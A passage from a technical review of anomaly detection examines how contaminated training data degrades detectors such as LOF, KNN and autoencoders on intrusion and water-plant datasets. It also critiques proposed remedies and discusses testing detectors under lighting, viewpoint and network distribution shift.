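With 5% mixed contamination, the autoencoder recognised less of the harmless traffic but detected more of some attacks, including infiltration and SQL injection, which it had mostly missed after clean training. The new threshold may explain both changes. If contamination brings the scores of attacks and harmless flows closer together, the threshold with the best F1 may flag more of both.

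Contamination can also have little effect. *RoSAS* (2023) tests a detector that learns from unlabelled data and 30 labelled anomalies, raising contamination from 0% to 8% on eleven datasets. Performance generally fell, but most detectors stayed stable on three datasets. The paper suggests that the added anomalies there may have been isolated records, which detectors can easily filter out. This fits the bot result, since thousands of similar flows are not isolated.

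### Eleven detectors on a water-treatment plant

Ozbek's group tested a wider range of methods on SWaT, with contamination budgets from 1% to 10%. The table uses their results, averaged over three random seeds. The last column is each detector's clean F1 minus its largest loss.

| Detector | What it compares | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | A sequence with its reconstruction | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
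| LOF | Crowding around a record and around its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| ABOD | Angles from a record to its neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | A record with its reconstruction | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a smooth boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | A record with its projection onto the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
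| HBOS | How common each measurement is on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| CBLOF | Distance to large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre fitted to the most compact records | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

The three methods that rely on nearby records (LOF, ABOD and KNN) were among the five best after training on clean data, but each lost more than 0.64 in F1 after training on contaminated data. Randomly adding 1% of attack records cut their F1 to between 0.31 and 0.40. One-class SVM, PCA, HBOS and isolation forest never lost more than 0.068.

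The sequence model, LSTM-AE, also fell to 0.440 at the 1% budget, almost its lowest score at any budget. The way attacks were added to its training data may have worsened the drop. The model reads windows of 30 consecutive records, and randomly chosen attack records placed side by side form windows that jump between unrelated moments. A network that learns to reproduce such jumps may also be able to reproduce almost any other input.

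These results come from one dataset, and Ozbek's group did not tune the detectors equally. It tried 426 settings for the ordinary autoencoder and 216 for LSTM-AE, but kept most of the classical methods near their default settings. It also chose the final neural models partly by how well they did under 10% targeted contamination, which should make them look more robust than untuned ones. LSTM-AE's F1 isn't directly comparable with the others because it is calculated over windows of 30 records instead of single records, and a window counts as an attack if any of its records is one. The random split probably also exaggerates the neighbour methods' losses.

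The main pattern also appears in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, which compared clean and contaminated training on 47 datasets. Average AUROC fell from 85.1 to 73.9 for a neighbour-distance detector and from 82.9 to 65.4 for LOF, but only from 79.6 to 76.4 for isolation forest. AUROC requires no threshold, so the damage must be in the scores themselves. However, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the clean and contaminated experiments used different test sets. Two weaker detectors scored over 10 points higher in the contaminated experiment, which contamination seems unlikely to explain.

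### Why neighbour distances fail first

In the sensor example, a faulty reading of 110 is about 94 above the highest normal readings, so a detector that scores readings by their distance to the fifth-nearest training record gives it a very high score. If the training set also contains five readings close to 110, that distance drops to almost nothing and the fault looks normal, whether the set has a thousand other records or a million.

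This explains how a 1% budget could do so much damage on SWaT. The neighbour methods were trained on samples of 50,000 records, which at that budget would include about 495 attack records, or one for every 110 attack records in the whole dataset. Because a water plant's readings change slowly, many attack records in the test set would have several close matches in the training sample.

Contamination also affects LOF, which flags a record when its surroundings are much emptier than those of its neighbours. In a clump of similar attack records, the surroundings are all about equally crowded, so no record stands out. ABOD uses angles, because the other records all lie in roughly the same direction from an outlier but on every side of a normal record. Contaminating records that surround an attack therefore make it look normal.

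Using more neighbours gives some protection. In the sensor example, the average distance to the 50 nearest records would still be about 85 after five bad readings enter the training set. It would collapse only if there were about 50 bad readings. Park and colleagues' detector also averages the distance to several neighbours, which are prototypes of normal patterns.

### Why density estimates move

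A density estimate must assign some probability to all of its training data, including the contamination. Suppose the sensor's faults cluster tightly around 110, with a standard deviation of 0.5, against 2 for its normal readings. If 12% of the training data are faults, a mixture of two bell curves would fit one curve to the faults, with a peak density of 0.12 / (0.5 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.096. The curve for normal readings would peak at 0.88 / (2 × √(2π)) ≈ 0.176 and fall below 0.096 at 1.1 standard deviations from its mean. About 27% of normal readings lie further out than that, so the detector would score them as more anomalous than a typical fault.

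With 1% faults, only about 1.1% of normal readings would look more anomalous than a typical fault, so a detector could still catch the faults by accepting a few more false alarms. In this example, the damage grows with the share of faults, whereas five bad records were enough to make the neighbour detector fail.

DAGMM fits a Gaussian mixture to compressed data and has no explicit way to handle outliers. Nkashama and colleagues say that contaminating records therefore shift its density estimate, which gives normal records low probability. DSEBM also estimates which records are probable, but it held up much better than DAGMM on KDDCUP, so detectors that use this approach can respond differently to contamination.

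### Why coarse summaries change little

HBOS divides the range of each measurement into ten bins and counts the training records in each. Suppose a bin holds 2% of the normal records and 10% of the attack records. At SWaT's largest budget, attacks make up about 9% of the final training set, so the bin's share rises from 2% to about 2.7%. That is still a small share, so HBOS still treats a record in that bin as unusual.

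PCA finds the directions in which the training data vary most and flags records that lie far from them. It depends on averages, which a few extreme values can distort, as they did to the mean-based limit in the sensor example. But the SWaT experiment scaled every measurement to between 0 and 1, so attack records that made up 9% of the training set could move an average by at most 0.09. Without this scaling, PCA might have done much worse.

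Isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from a random sample of 256 records. At the smallest budget, a tree's sample would contain only two or three attack records, and at the largest about 23. If these come from different attacks, most still take few cuts to isolate.

Ozbek and colleagues set the one-class SVM to leave no more than 1% of its training records outside its boundary. When 9% of those records are attacks, at least eight ninths of the attacks must fall inside the boundary or on its edge. The detector still did well because its scores ranked most attacks above normal records, and the group replaced the boundary with a threshold chosen using correctly labelled data. An operator who relied on the original boundary might have missed many attacks.

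These four methods are insensitive to a few bad training records because they summarize the data coarsely, but a coarse summary can also fail to distinguish an attack that looks almost normal. Even after clean training, isolation forest missed 42% of attacks and HBOS missed 34%, while LOF missed 14%.

### What autoencoders learn to reproduce

An autoencoder learns common patterns first because they contribute more to its training error. For example, suppose a linear model learns to reproduce 990 identical normal records and 10 identical attack records that share no features with them. At each training step, the part of a pattern that the model can't yet reproduce is multiplied by 1 − ηn, where n is the number of records with that pattern and η is the learning rate. If η is 0.0005, this factor is 0.505 for the normal pattern and 0.995 for the attack.

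| Training steps | Normal pattern not yet learned | Attack pattern not yet learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 0.7% |

The reconstruction error separates attacks from normal records almost perfectly after 10 steps, but barely separates them after 1,000. This could explain how 1% of bot traffic made an autoencoder miss bots completely, although a real network is much more complicated. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) cites several papers which found that autoencoders fairly easily reproduce the anomalies in their training data.

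*What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proves a more general result for an autoencoder with one hidden layer in which only the encoder is trained. If normal records form tight clusters and some further conditions hold, then for a period early in training every normal record has a lower error than every outlier far enough from the clusters. This period is shorter if outliers are more common, the clusters are looser or their sizes differ more.

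*Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) argues that stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. In the linear example, the detector would learn a harmless pattern with only 10 records, such as a monthly backup, exactly as slowly as the attack. A detector stopped after 10 steps would catch the attack but also raise an alarm at every backup. An operator without labelled data would also have no direct way to tell when to stop.

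### Separating the outliers from the data

One long-standing remedy is robust PCA. It treats the training data as a table X, with one row per record, and splits it into a regular part L and a part S that holds the outliers:

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = X

The first term, the sum of L's singular values, is small when a few patterns can describe all the rows. The second term, the sum of the absolute values in S, is small when most of S is zero. The number λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. If one sensor briefly gives an absurd value, moving that single entry to S adds less to the weighted total than keeping it in L would, so L stays simple.

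A robust autoencoder replaces L with whatever an autoencoder can reconstruct well. It alternates between training the network on X − S and moving the largest remaining errors into S. It can handle curved patterns that PCA can't represent.

Both methods should work best against scattered errors. If 68,000 bot flows are nearly identical, they add just one simple pattern to L, while moving them all to S would add a large penalty, so they would probably stay in L, the "regular" part. Versions that move whole records into S have much the same problem, because each record moved still adds to the penalty.

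The network and water-treatment studies offer little evidence on either method. Nkashama and colleagues mention both methods without testing them, and the SWaT experiment used ordinary PCA. That experiment also included MCD, a detector from robust statistics that fits its centre and spread to the most compact subset of the records. MCD's F1 fell by 0.126, more than ordinary PCA's. A high breakdown point prevents arbitrarily bad estimates of the centre, but it doesn't guarantee a stable F1, and a single centre may poorly describe a plant with several operating states.

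### Discarding suspect records

DUAD is designed to remove the contamination during training. It clusters the training data and keeps the low-variance clusters, on the assumption that normal records resemble each other more than anomalies do. It then trains an autoencoder on the selected records, clusters all the data again using the autoencoder's compressed codes, and makes a new selection. It repeats the training and selection until the selection is stable.

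This worked very well on NSL-KDD, where DUAD's F1 was almost the same at every contamination rate. But on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 its F1 fell by 23.8 points, slightly more than the 21 points the DAE lost without any cleaning. At 12% contamination DUAD still scored 1.7 points higher than the DAE, but the difference has a standard error of about 1 point because results varied between runs, so it could easily be due to chance. Nkashama and colleagues add that DUAD is very slow on large datasets because it repeatedly clusters the whole training set.

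The assumption about variance also seems doubtful for network attacks, because automated attacks can produce flows that are more alike than those of ordinary users. A detector that keeps the most uniform clusters might keep the attack traffic and discard unusual but harmless traffic.

*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) presents a method that guesses the labels instead. At each stage of training, the method treats the highest-scoring records as probable anomalies and trains the model to separate them from the rest. On a standard set of small photographs, this brought AUROC to within 0.8 points of the score from training on clean data. But the paper's experiments on 30 tabular datasets gave the method the true contamination rate of 10%, which an operator wouldn't know.

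A wrong contamination rate may do less harm than expected. In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave incorrect rates to three detectors (isolation forest, LOF and one-class SVM) and found that they still performed well, and sometimes better. In common implementations of the first two, however, the rate only sets the threshold and doesn't affect training. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that use the rate to decide which records to discard.

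### Pulling codes towards a learned centre

In 2024, the group behind the intrusion-detection experiments proposed a remedy of its own, an autoencoder called DAE-LR. The encoder compresses each record x into a code z, and training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

where x̂ is the reconstruction, c is a centre that the network learns along with its other parameters, and λ sets the strength of the pull towards it. Normal records are in the majority, so the centre should settle among their codes. The hope is that an attack record can't keep a distinctive enough code to be reconstructed well. But the penalty applies equally to all records, and a common attack can still reduce the total error if the network gives it a code of its own.

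The 2024 paper presents this model as more resistant to contamination. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, however, its results for DAE-LR and DUAD-LR (DUAD with the same change) are identical to the 2022 results for DAE and DUAD. Both DAE and DAE-LR, for example, have an F1 of 63.0% after clean training and 42.0% at 12% contamination. New experiments with different random splits would almost never reproduce the old averages to the first decimal place, so these are almost certainly the same results under new names.

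The most likely explanation is that the model changed little despite its new name. In 2022, Nkashama and colleagues had already added a penalty on code size to their DAE, which amounts to the formula above with c fixed at zero. Letting the network learn c may make no difference. If the encoder's last layer is linear and both it and the decoder's first layer have adjustable constants, the network can subtract c from every code and add it back in the decoder, so any solution with a learned centre has an equivalent solution with the centre at zero.

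This removes most of the support for the remedy on that dataset. The rows repeat figures from 2022, when they were part of the evidence that state-of-the-art detectors were sensitive to contamination. If DAE-LR now beats an ordinary autoencoder there, the comparison must depend on new and weaker results for an autoencoder without the penalty. That comparison could still be valid if the group tuned both models equally well and trained them on the same splits. For DUAD-LR, the duplicated row shows no gain over the 2022 version. Evidence for the penalty therefore has to come from the other datasets, ideally with the same network trained at several values of λ, including zero.

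### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods also try to find the contamination before it can do harm. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, use the early phase of training. Their method, Bopeto, doesn't need to know the contamination rate:

1. It trains an autoencoder for only ten iterations.
2. After each iteration, it measures how similar every record is to its reconstruction.
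3. It calculates how much this similarity jumps around from one iteration to the next.
4. An isolation forest looks for records with unusual jumps, and Bopeto deletes them.

Any detector can then train on the remaining records. Masakuna's group reports that F1 improved by an average of 11.2% across eight models and ten datasets. Neighbour methods gained the most, as expected given their sensitivity to contamination. On the revised KDD data, LOF's average F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.76, while the autoencoder's stayed at 0.93.

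Bopeto has trouble when more than about 23% of the data are anomalies, and it deletes records even from clean datasets. The group considers it acceptable to keep at least 90% of normal records, but this would be a poor tradeoff at low contamination rates. With 10,000 normal records and 100 attacks, Bopeto could meet this standard and still delete 1,000 normal records to remove at most 100 attacks. If the deleted records include all the monthly backups, the detector will raise false alarms about later backups.

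The printed results also need checking. One table lists a gain of 0.58 for LOF on the KDD data, but another lists the same gain under a different dataset, and several rows appear to be shifted one column to the right. Two of the p-values are above 1, which is impossible. The experiments don't include DAE-LR, the same group's earlier remedy, so they can't show whether cleaning the data works better.

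*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (2025) divides the training set into random subsets, trains a model on each and scores all the records with every model. The models should give similar scores to common normal records but different scores to a rare anomaly that was in only some of the subsets. The method should work less well for a common attack. If the 68,000 bot flows were divided among ten subsets, each model would train on about 6,800 of them, and all ten might score bots as normal.

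Other methods keep suspect records but give them less influence. *CLEANet* (2025) does this for time series by adjusting how much each reconstruction error counts in training. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* applies the idea to neighbour distances. It gives each training record a trust weight, which is lower if the record is far from its neighbours, and divides every distance to that record by its weight. Being close to an isolated anomaly then no longer makes a new item look normal.

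The weights averaged 0.70 for anomalies and 1.16 for normal records, and they raised average AUROC by 2.8 points. In a separate test in the same paper, the gain grew from 0.1 points at 2% contamination to 2.0 points at 20%. The full method, which also fine-tunes a large pretrained model, lost 5.9 points to contamination, compared with 11 for ordinary neighbour distances. Because the method uses 50 neighbours to judge each record, attack records in a group of more than 50 similar ones could be judged against one another and rated as highly trustworthy.

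An operator who can't retrain a detector could try to correct its scores afterwards. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) combines these scores with evidence gathered when new items arrive, for example from LOF, expert knowledge or a model trained on images and text. It reports good results on eight image datasets and 26 tabular ones. But if contamination has made bots look entirely normal to the detector, only the added evidence can help identify them.

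It is hard to say which remedy works best, because in most of these papers the researchers tested their own method on data they chose. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, Donné, Davis and colleagues compared several remedies on four public machine-condition datasets. The remedies could improve on classical detectors, especially on time series, but the benefit varied between datasets and required much more computing. The damage from contamination depended on how the anomalies were distributed as well as how many there were.

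Where analysts are available, the most practical use of these methods may be to choose which records they should check. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026), which deals with images of manufactured products, ranks the training images by how suspicious they are, so that an annotator can find and remove defective ones with little effort. An analyst could do the same with network traffic, and after recognising only a few flows from a botnet, could search the training set for the rest.

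## Testing with unfamiliar test data

A detector trained on clean data can still fail when the data change later. For most models, testing for this is simple in principle. A robust classifier of road signs should give the same answer in fog as in sunshine, so a tester adds fog and counts the errors. This standard doesn't suit an anomaly detector, which is meant to react to unusual data. If it ignored everything unlike its training set, its output would be stable but it would miss the anomalies.

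In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tried to make a product-defect detector less sensitive to lighting, viewpoint and noise. The detector divides a photograph into 256 patches and measures how far each one is from the most similar patch in a stored set of defect-free images. Muhamath added a filter that discounts deviations spread across the whole image, since a change in lighting affects every patch while a scratch affects only a few. On photographs of aircraft engine blades, many of them in new light or from new angles, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.73. But on four products photographed under constant conditions, it fell from 0.99 to 0.91, because real defects also cause broad, regular deviations, which the filter removed too.

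### Four cases

A tester therefore has to sort test data by what they are as well as by how familiar they look.

| Case | In a bottling plant | On a network | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar normal | A good bottle in the usual light | Email and browsing like those in the training set | Pass |
| Unfamiliar normal | A good bottle in dimmer light | Calls on a newly approved video service | Pass |
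| Known anomaly | A crack of a kind the plant has recorded | An attack of a type the builders had examples of | Flag |
| New anomaly | A defect nobody has seen before | An attack of a type nobody has seen before | Flag |

A detector that flags everything unfamiliar gets three of the four cases right, and so does one that flags only the anomalies its builders knew about. Each case needs its own error rate, because an average over all four would make these two detectors look alike. Even a detector trained only on normal data can have an advantage on known types of anomalies, because builders often use them to choose its settings and threshold.

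The task description determines which case an item belongs to, not how unusual the item looks. If the task is to remove defective bottles, a good bottle photographed in dim light should pass. But if the plant uses the same camera to check that its lamps work, the same photograph should raise an alarm.

The network example is harder because flows from a new video service may look as strange as flows from a new botnet, and the main difference may be that the company has approved the service. At a company that wants to know about all unapproved software, the same flows would be anomalies until the company approved the service. When the tester lists the attacks in advance, the tester therefore also has to decide which new services count as legitimate. If the features do not distinguish the service from an attack, no detector can pass one and flag the other, and the operator needs better features.

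### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Researchers classify changes in data by which part of the probability distribution changes. Let P be the distribution of items x and labels y during training, and Q the distribution later. The joint probability P(x, y) equals P(x)P(y | x), and it also equals P(y)P(x | y). This gives three standard definitions:

covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

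label shift: Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y)

concept drift: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x)

Suppose a plant uses a model to identify defective bottles from photographs. A dimmer lamp causes covariate shift, because the photographs change but the standard for a good bottle does not. Label shift occurs if cracks become more common but look the same as before. Concept drift occurs if the plant starts to accept bottles with small bubbles that it used to reject, because the same photograph then gets a different label.

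Covariate shift and label shift leave the task unchanged, but concept drift can change it. The bubbles change the task. In the earlier example of a port that attackers favour, a rise in the number of attacks doubled the probability that a flow on that port was an attack. This fits the formulas for both label shift and concept drift, although nobody changed what counts as an attack. The tester therefore has to check whether the labelling rule has changed, which can't be determined from the formulas alone.

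The definition of covariate shift is also incomplete, because it requires P(y | x) to be the same in the training and test data, and P(y | x) is undefined for inputs that never occur in training. If the training data contain no dim photographs, for example, only the task description can determine the correct labels for dim photographs.

Papers also use the terms for types of shift differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) associates label shift mainly with how people prepare a dataset, for example by reweighting or mislabelling its classes. *COOkeD* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in P(y) that introduces new classes, which would include a new type of attack. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines covariate shift in images as a change in fine detail while the distribution of coarse content stays the same. By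 that definition, a dimmer lamp doesn't cause covariate shift, because it also changes the coarse brightness.

### Should familiar things in unfamiliar conditions pass?

Researchers who work on out-of-distribution detection disagree most sharply. They develop methods to detect when a classifier receives images of classes absent from its training data. Salehi and colleagues treat novelty detection, where only one class is known, as an extreme case of a closely related problem, so the dispute also matters for anomaly detectors.

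Researchers disagree about whether an out-of-distribution detector should flag a familiar class in unfamiliar conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that rejecting such images contradicts the aim of building models that generalise beyond their training data. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies instead treat all images in changed conditions as out-of-distribution, so that detectors flag more than new classes.

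The same paper describes a compromise by Averly and Chao, in which whether the alarm should sound depends on whether the classifier labels the image correctly. If the classifier mistakes the blurry dog for a cat, the alarm should sound. This is sensible for someone running one classifier, but the correct answers differ from model to model, which makes alarms hard to compare. The compromise also doesn't work for a detector trained only on normal data, because it predicts no classes to check.

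Existing methods don't separate the two kinds of change well. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven of them and found that none could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting many shifted images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

For defects and attacks, it seems best to follow the task description and let good bottles pass in any light. A plant that wants to know when a lamp has dimmed can install a separate alarm. If a single alarm covers both bottles and lamps, staff can't tell whether to discard the bottle or replace the lamp.

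### Running the test

A test of robustness to unfamiliar data can follow four steps.

1. List the changes that the detector is likely to meet where it will work, and how large they could be. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) names lighting, temperature, humidity, tool wear and new batches of material as causes of gradual change in factories. If a plant replaces its lamps once they have lost 30% of their brightness, the test should go at least that far.
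2. Apply each change to normal and anomalous items alike.
3. Keep the threshold from the original conditions, and record recall and the false-positive rate for each change separately.
4. Set a new threshold using normal data from the changed conditions, and measure again.

The third step shows what happens if nobody notices the change, and the fourth shows how much a new threshold would help. Suppose a detector scores good bottles 1 and cracked ones 3, with a threshold of 2.

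| Photographs | Good bottle | Cracked bottle | Result with the old threshold | Result with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual light | 1 | 3 | No errors | Not needed |
| Dim light that adds 4 to every score | 5 | 7 | Flags every good bottle | No errors at 6 |
| Dim light that hides the crack | 5 | 5 | Flags every good bottle | No threshold works |

AUROC for the dim photographs alone (second row) is still a perfect 1, so the tester also needs the error rates from step 3.

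The example also shows why the change must affect both classes. If the tester dims only the good bottles, they score 5 and the cracked ones 3, so AUROC is 0 even if the detector would rank the bottles perfectly if all were dim. Dimming only the cracked bottles gives an AUROC of 1 even when the cracks are invisible, because the detector is reacting to the light.

Muhamath tested a detector with and without a filter on images of one product, a bottle, adding artificial noise either to the good bottles only or to the defective ones too. The filtered detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 when only the good bottles had noise and 0.92 when both did. The unfiltered detector scored about 0.73 in both cases. At a threshold that flagged 5% of good bottles in clear photographs, the unfiltered detector flagged 100% of good bottles in noisy photographs, while the filtered detector flagged 5%. Muhamath developed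 the filter on this product, so it probably performs better here than it would on other products.

### Darker and smaller photographs

*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, October 2026) ran a test of this kind on stronger detectors. It covered logical anomalies, such as a missing screw or a juice bottle with the wrong fruit on its label, and simulated capture shifts, which are changes in how a camera takes the images. Each test image, normal or anomalous, had an equal chance of staying as it was, losing 20%, 40% or 60% of its brightness, or shrinking by 5%, 10% or 15% as if the camera had moved back. The study calculated one AUROC over the whole mixture and repeated the random assignment 100 times.

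Four of the detectors were normal-reference methods, which score an image at least partly by its distance from stored or learned normal data. Efe and Temizel compared them with their own classifier, which learned to separate normal images from synthetic anomalies. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five products.

| Detector | Unaltered images | Mixed conditions | Lost within conditions | Lost between conditions |
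|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Classifier, trained with brightness and zoom changes | 94.9 | 94.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Classifier, trained without them | 93.2 | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The normal-reference detectors lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points, and the two that scored highest on unaltered images lost the most. PatchCore lost the least, but its score on unaltered images was closer to 50, the score expected by chance, so it had less room to fall.

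The last two columns separate two kinds of failure. To calculate them, Efe and Temizel also measured AUROC within each of the six altered conditions and averaged the results, which gave 75.0 for CSAD. The drop from 97.7 to 75.0 is lost discrimination, meaning that CSAD is worse at ranking anomalies above normal images even when all the images are equally dark or equally small. The further drop to 68.1 occurs because scores shift between conditions, so a dark image of a good product can score higher than a bright image of a faulty one. This shift has a large effect in the mixed test because about six in seven comparisons between a normal image and an anomaly involve two different conditions.

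(The average leaves out the unaltered images, although they make up a seventh of the mixture. Including them would move about 3 of CSAD's points from lost discrimination to moving scores, but wouldn't change which kind of loss is larger for any of the four detectors.)

Resetting the threshold for each condition repairs only the losses caused by score shifts between conditions, because it is equivalent to adding a constant to every score from that condition, which leaves their order unchanged. SALAD could recover much of its loss this way if the plant measures its lighting and camera position to determine which threshold to use. CSAD would still rank images badly within each condition.

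The classifier lost only 0.8 points, but its training included brightness and zoom changes over the same ranges as the test. Efe and Temizel therefore base their claim on the version trained without these changes, which lost 0.7 points. That version's training still included blur and noise. They suggest that the classifier holds up because it weighs evidence of normality against evidence of anomalies, and a change in light affects both, but they haven't shown that this is the reason.

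The classifier also takes manual work to build. A person has to describe each product, a language model proposes 20 types of anomaly, an image editor adds them to normal photographs, and people check the results. On unaltered images, the better version scored 2.8 points below CSAD. Efe and Temizel didn't separately measure how well the classifier detects real anomalies outside the generated types, so their study shows that it handles unfamiliar normal images but leaves its performance on new anomalies largely untested.

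### Benchmarks with real shifts

Multiplying every pixel by 0.4 crudely imitates a dark factory, where camera images are also noisier and the light is uneven. Several public datasets instead contain real changes recorded by a camera or on a network.

| Benchmark | Contents | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| AeBAD-S | Aircraft engine blades | Background, lighting and viewpoint |
| RobustAD | Metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags | Five or six sets of capture conditions for each |
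| MVTec AD 2 | Eight kinds of product | Lighting |
| M²AD | 999 objects in ten categories | Every combination of 12 viewpoints and 10 lightings |
| AnoShift | More than ten years of network traffic | Whatever changed over that time |

MVTec AD 2 has a private test set. Its makers keep the answers secret so that developers can't tune a detector to it. *SuperADD* (2026) describes a 2026 competition that used it. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (Cao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents M²AD, a dataset of 119,880 photographs. It shows each object under every lighting condition and from every angle in the dataset, so a tester can change one condition and keep the object the same. This combines the realism of a recording with the control of a simulation.

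*AnoShift* (2022) divides a long recording of network traffic by date so that a tester can train a detector on early years and test it on later ones. The shift comes from real traffic, but services, users and attacks all change at once. An operator who wants to find out how a detector responds to one new service would do better to record that service's traffic separately and add it to otherwise unchanged test traffic.

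A benchmark with varied conditions doesn't necessarily test for shift between training and test data. *RAD* (2024) includes free camera angles, uneven light and blur, but its training and test images weren't deliberately made to differ. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tests detectors on real factory data, although Efe and Temizel describe its shift as a random drift applied to each test image.

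Detectors that do well under constant conditions tend to do much worse on these benchmarks. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) tested Dinomaly, a detector that reaches an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD, an older benchmark without shift. It scored 79.5% on AeBAD-S and 73.4% on RobustAD. Part of this gap may be due to harder defects in the newer datasets.

### A new threshold or a new reference

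New normal data can sometimes restore a detector's lost discrimination, but a new threshold can't. Suppose a detector records the brightness of a bottle and the visibility of any crack, and scores each bottle by its distance from the nearest stored normal bottle. At first, the only stored bottle is at (1, 0). In poor light, a good bottle at (0.3, 0) scores 0.7 and a cracked one at (0.5, 0.3) scores 0.58, so the detector wrongly ranks the good bottle as more anomalous. If the plant adds data from two good bottles photographed in poor light, at (0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0), the good bottle scores 0 and the cracked one 0.3.

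Cao and Nghiem's group measured how often this works. Using four different image-recognition networks, they built detectors that compare each image with its nearest neighbours in a store of normal ones. On RobustAD, they took every changed condition in which a detector lost at least 5 points of AUROC and added 16 normal images from that condition to its store. The measure was the share of the loss recovered:

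φ = (AUROC after the update − AUROC before it) / (original AUROC − AUROC before it)

The detectors had lost 20 to 45 points on average, and the median φ was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the network. The original store was also given 16 more images, which ruled out more data alone as the explanation for the gain. So the features still contained most of the information about defects, but the stored examples were out of date.

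The group also proves that the best possible detector does as well as before if a change alters every image in the same reversible way, but that no update can recover all the lost information if the change varies from image to image in a way that resembles a defect. Efe and Temizel didn't update any detector's normal data, so doing this might recover some of CSAD's lost discrimination.

Setting a new threshold also requires enough normal data. Suppose a plant photographs n good bottles in the new light and sets the threshold at their highest score. If all the good bottles come from the same distribution, the next bottle's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected false-positive rate is therefore 11% with eight photographs and 1% with 99.

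### Calibrating on eight photographs

Eight photographs may still be enough to correct the features from which a detector calculates its scores. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to do this without retraining the detector. The method takes up to eight images from the new conditions that someone has checked and found normal. At each position in the image, it finds how these examples differ from one another and removes those differences from both the stored and the new images. If the eight bottles differ near the neck mainly in how much the glass reflects, for instance, reflections there no longer count as unusual.

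On AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2, the correction raised AUROC by an average of 13.8 points across seven detectors. It had little effect on datasets without a designed shift. Han and colleagues found that calibrating with images from the original training conditions gave almost no improvement, so the calibration images have to come from the new conditions.

A plant may not check its eight images carefully, so Han and colleagues replaced some of them with images of defective products. The table shows the resulting change in AUROC, in points, for three of the detectors on MVTec AD 2.

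| Defective images among the eight | PatchCore | PaDiM | AnomalyDINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.8 | +21.7 | +10.3 |
| 1 | +11.7 | +18.7 | +7.3 |
| 2 | +8.0 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| 3 | +2.6 | +7.5 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −1.7 | +3.4 | −3.0 |

One defective image lowers each method's score by about 3 points. The ability to locate defects declines sooner, and with two defective images PatchCore already located them less well than it did without any correction. Han and colleagues suggest that a plant with few defects might skip checking the images. If 2% of products are defective, eight random ones include at least one defect about 15% of the time, and four or more about once in 100,000 times. But defects often come in runs, for example when a machine goes out of adjustment, and the first eight products after a change in the line may be the riskiest to use unchecked.

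A more serious problem with these gains is that an object used for calibration could appear again in the test, because MVTec AD 2 contains several photographs of the same physical objects in different light. When Han and colleagues removed all such photographs, PatchCore's gain fell from 14.8 points to 0.6, and the average gain across the seven detectors on this dataset fell from 18.3 points to 1.6. The correction had probably removed the peculiarities of particular normal objects, making them look especially normal when they appeared again.

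The smaller gains seem the better guide because a plant normally inspects each bottle once, although Han and colleagues argue that their main test matches a plant that calibrates on part of a batch and inspects the rest. The contamination results also come from the main test, and they probably overstate how much of the gain remains when a few defective images get into the calibration images. Cao and Nghiem's group also took its 16 normal images from the test set, so its result should be checked in the same way.

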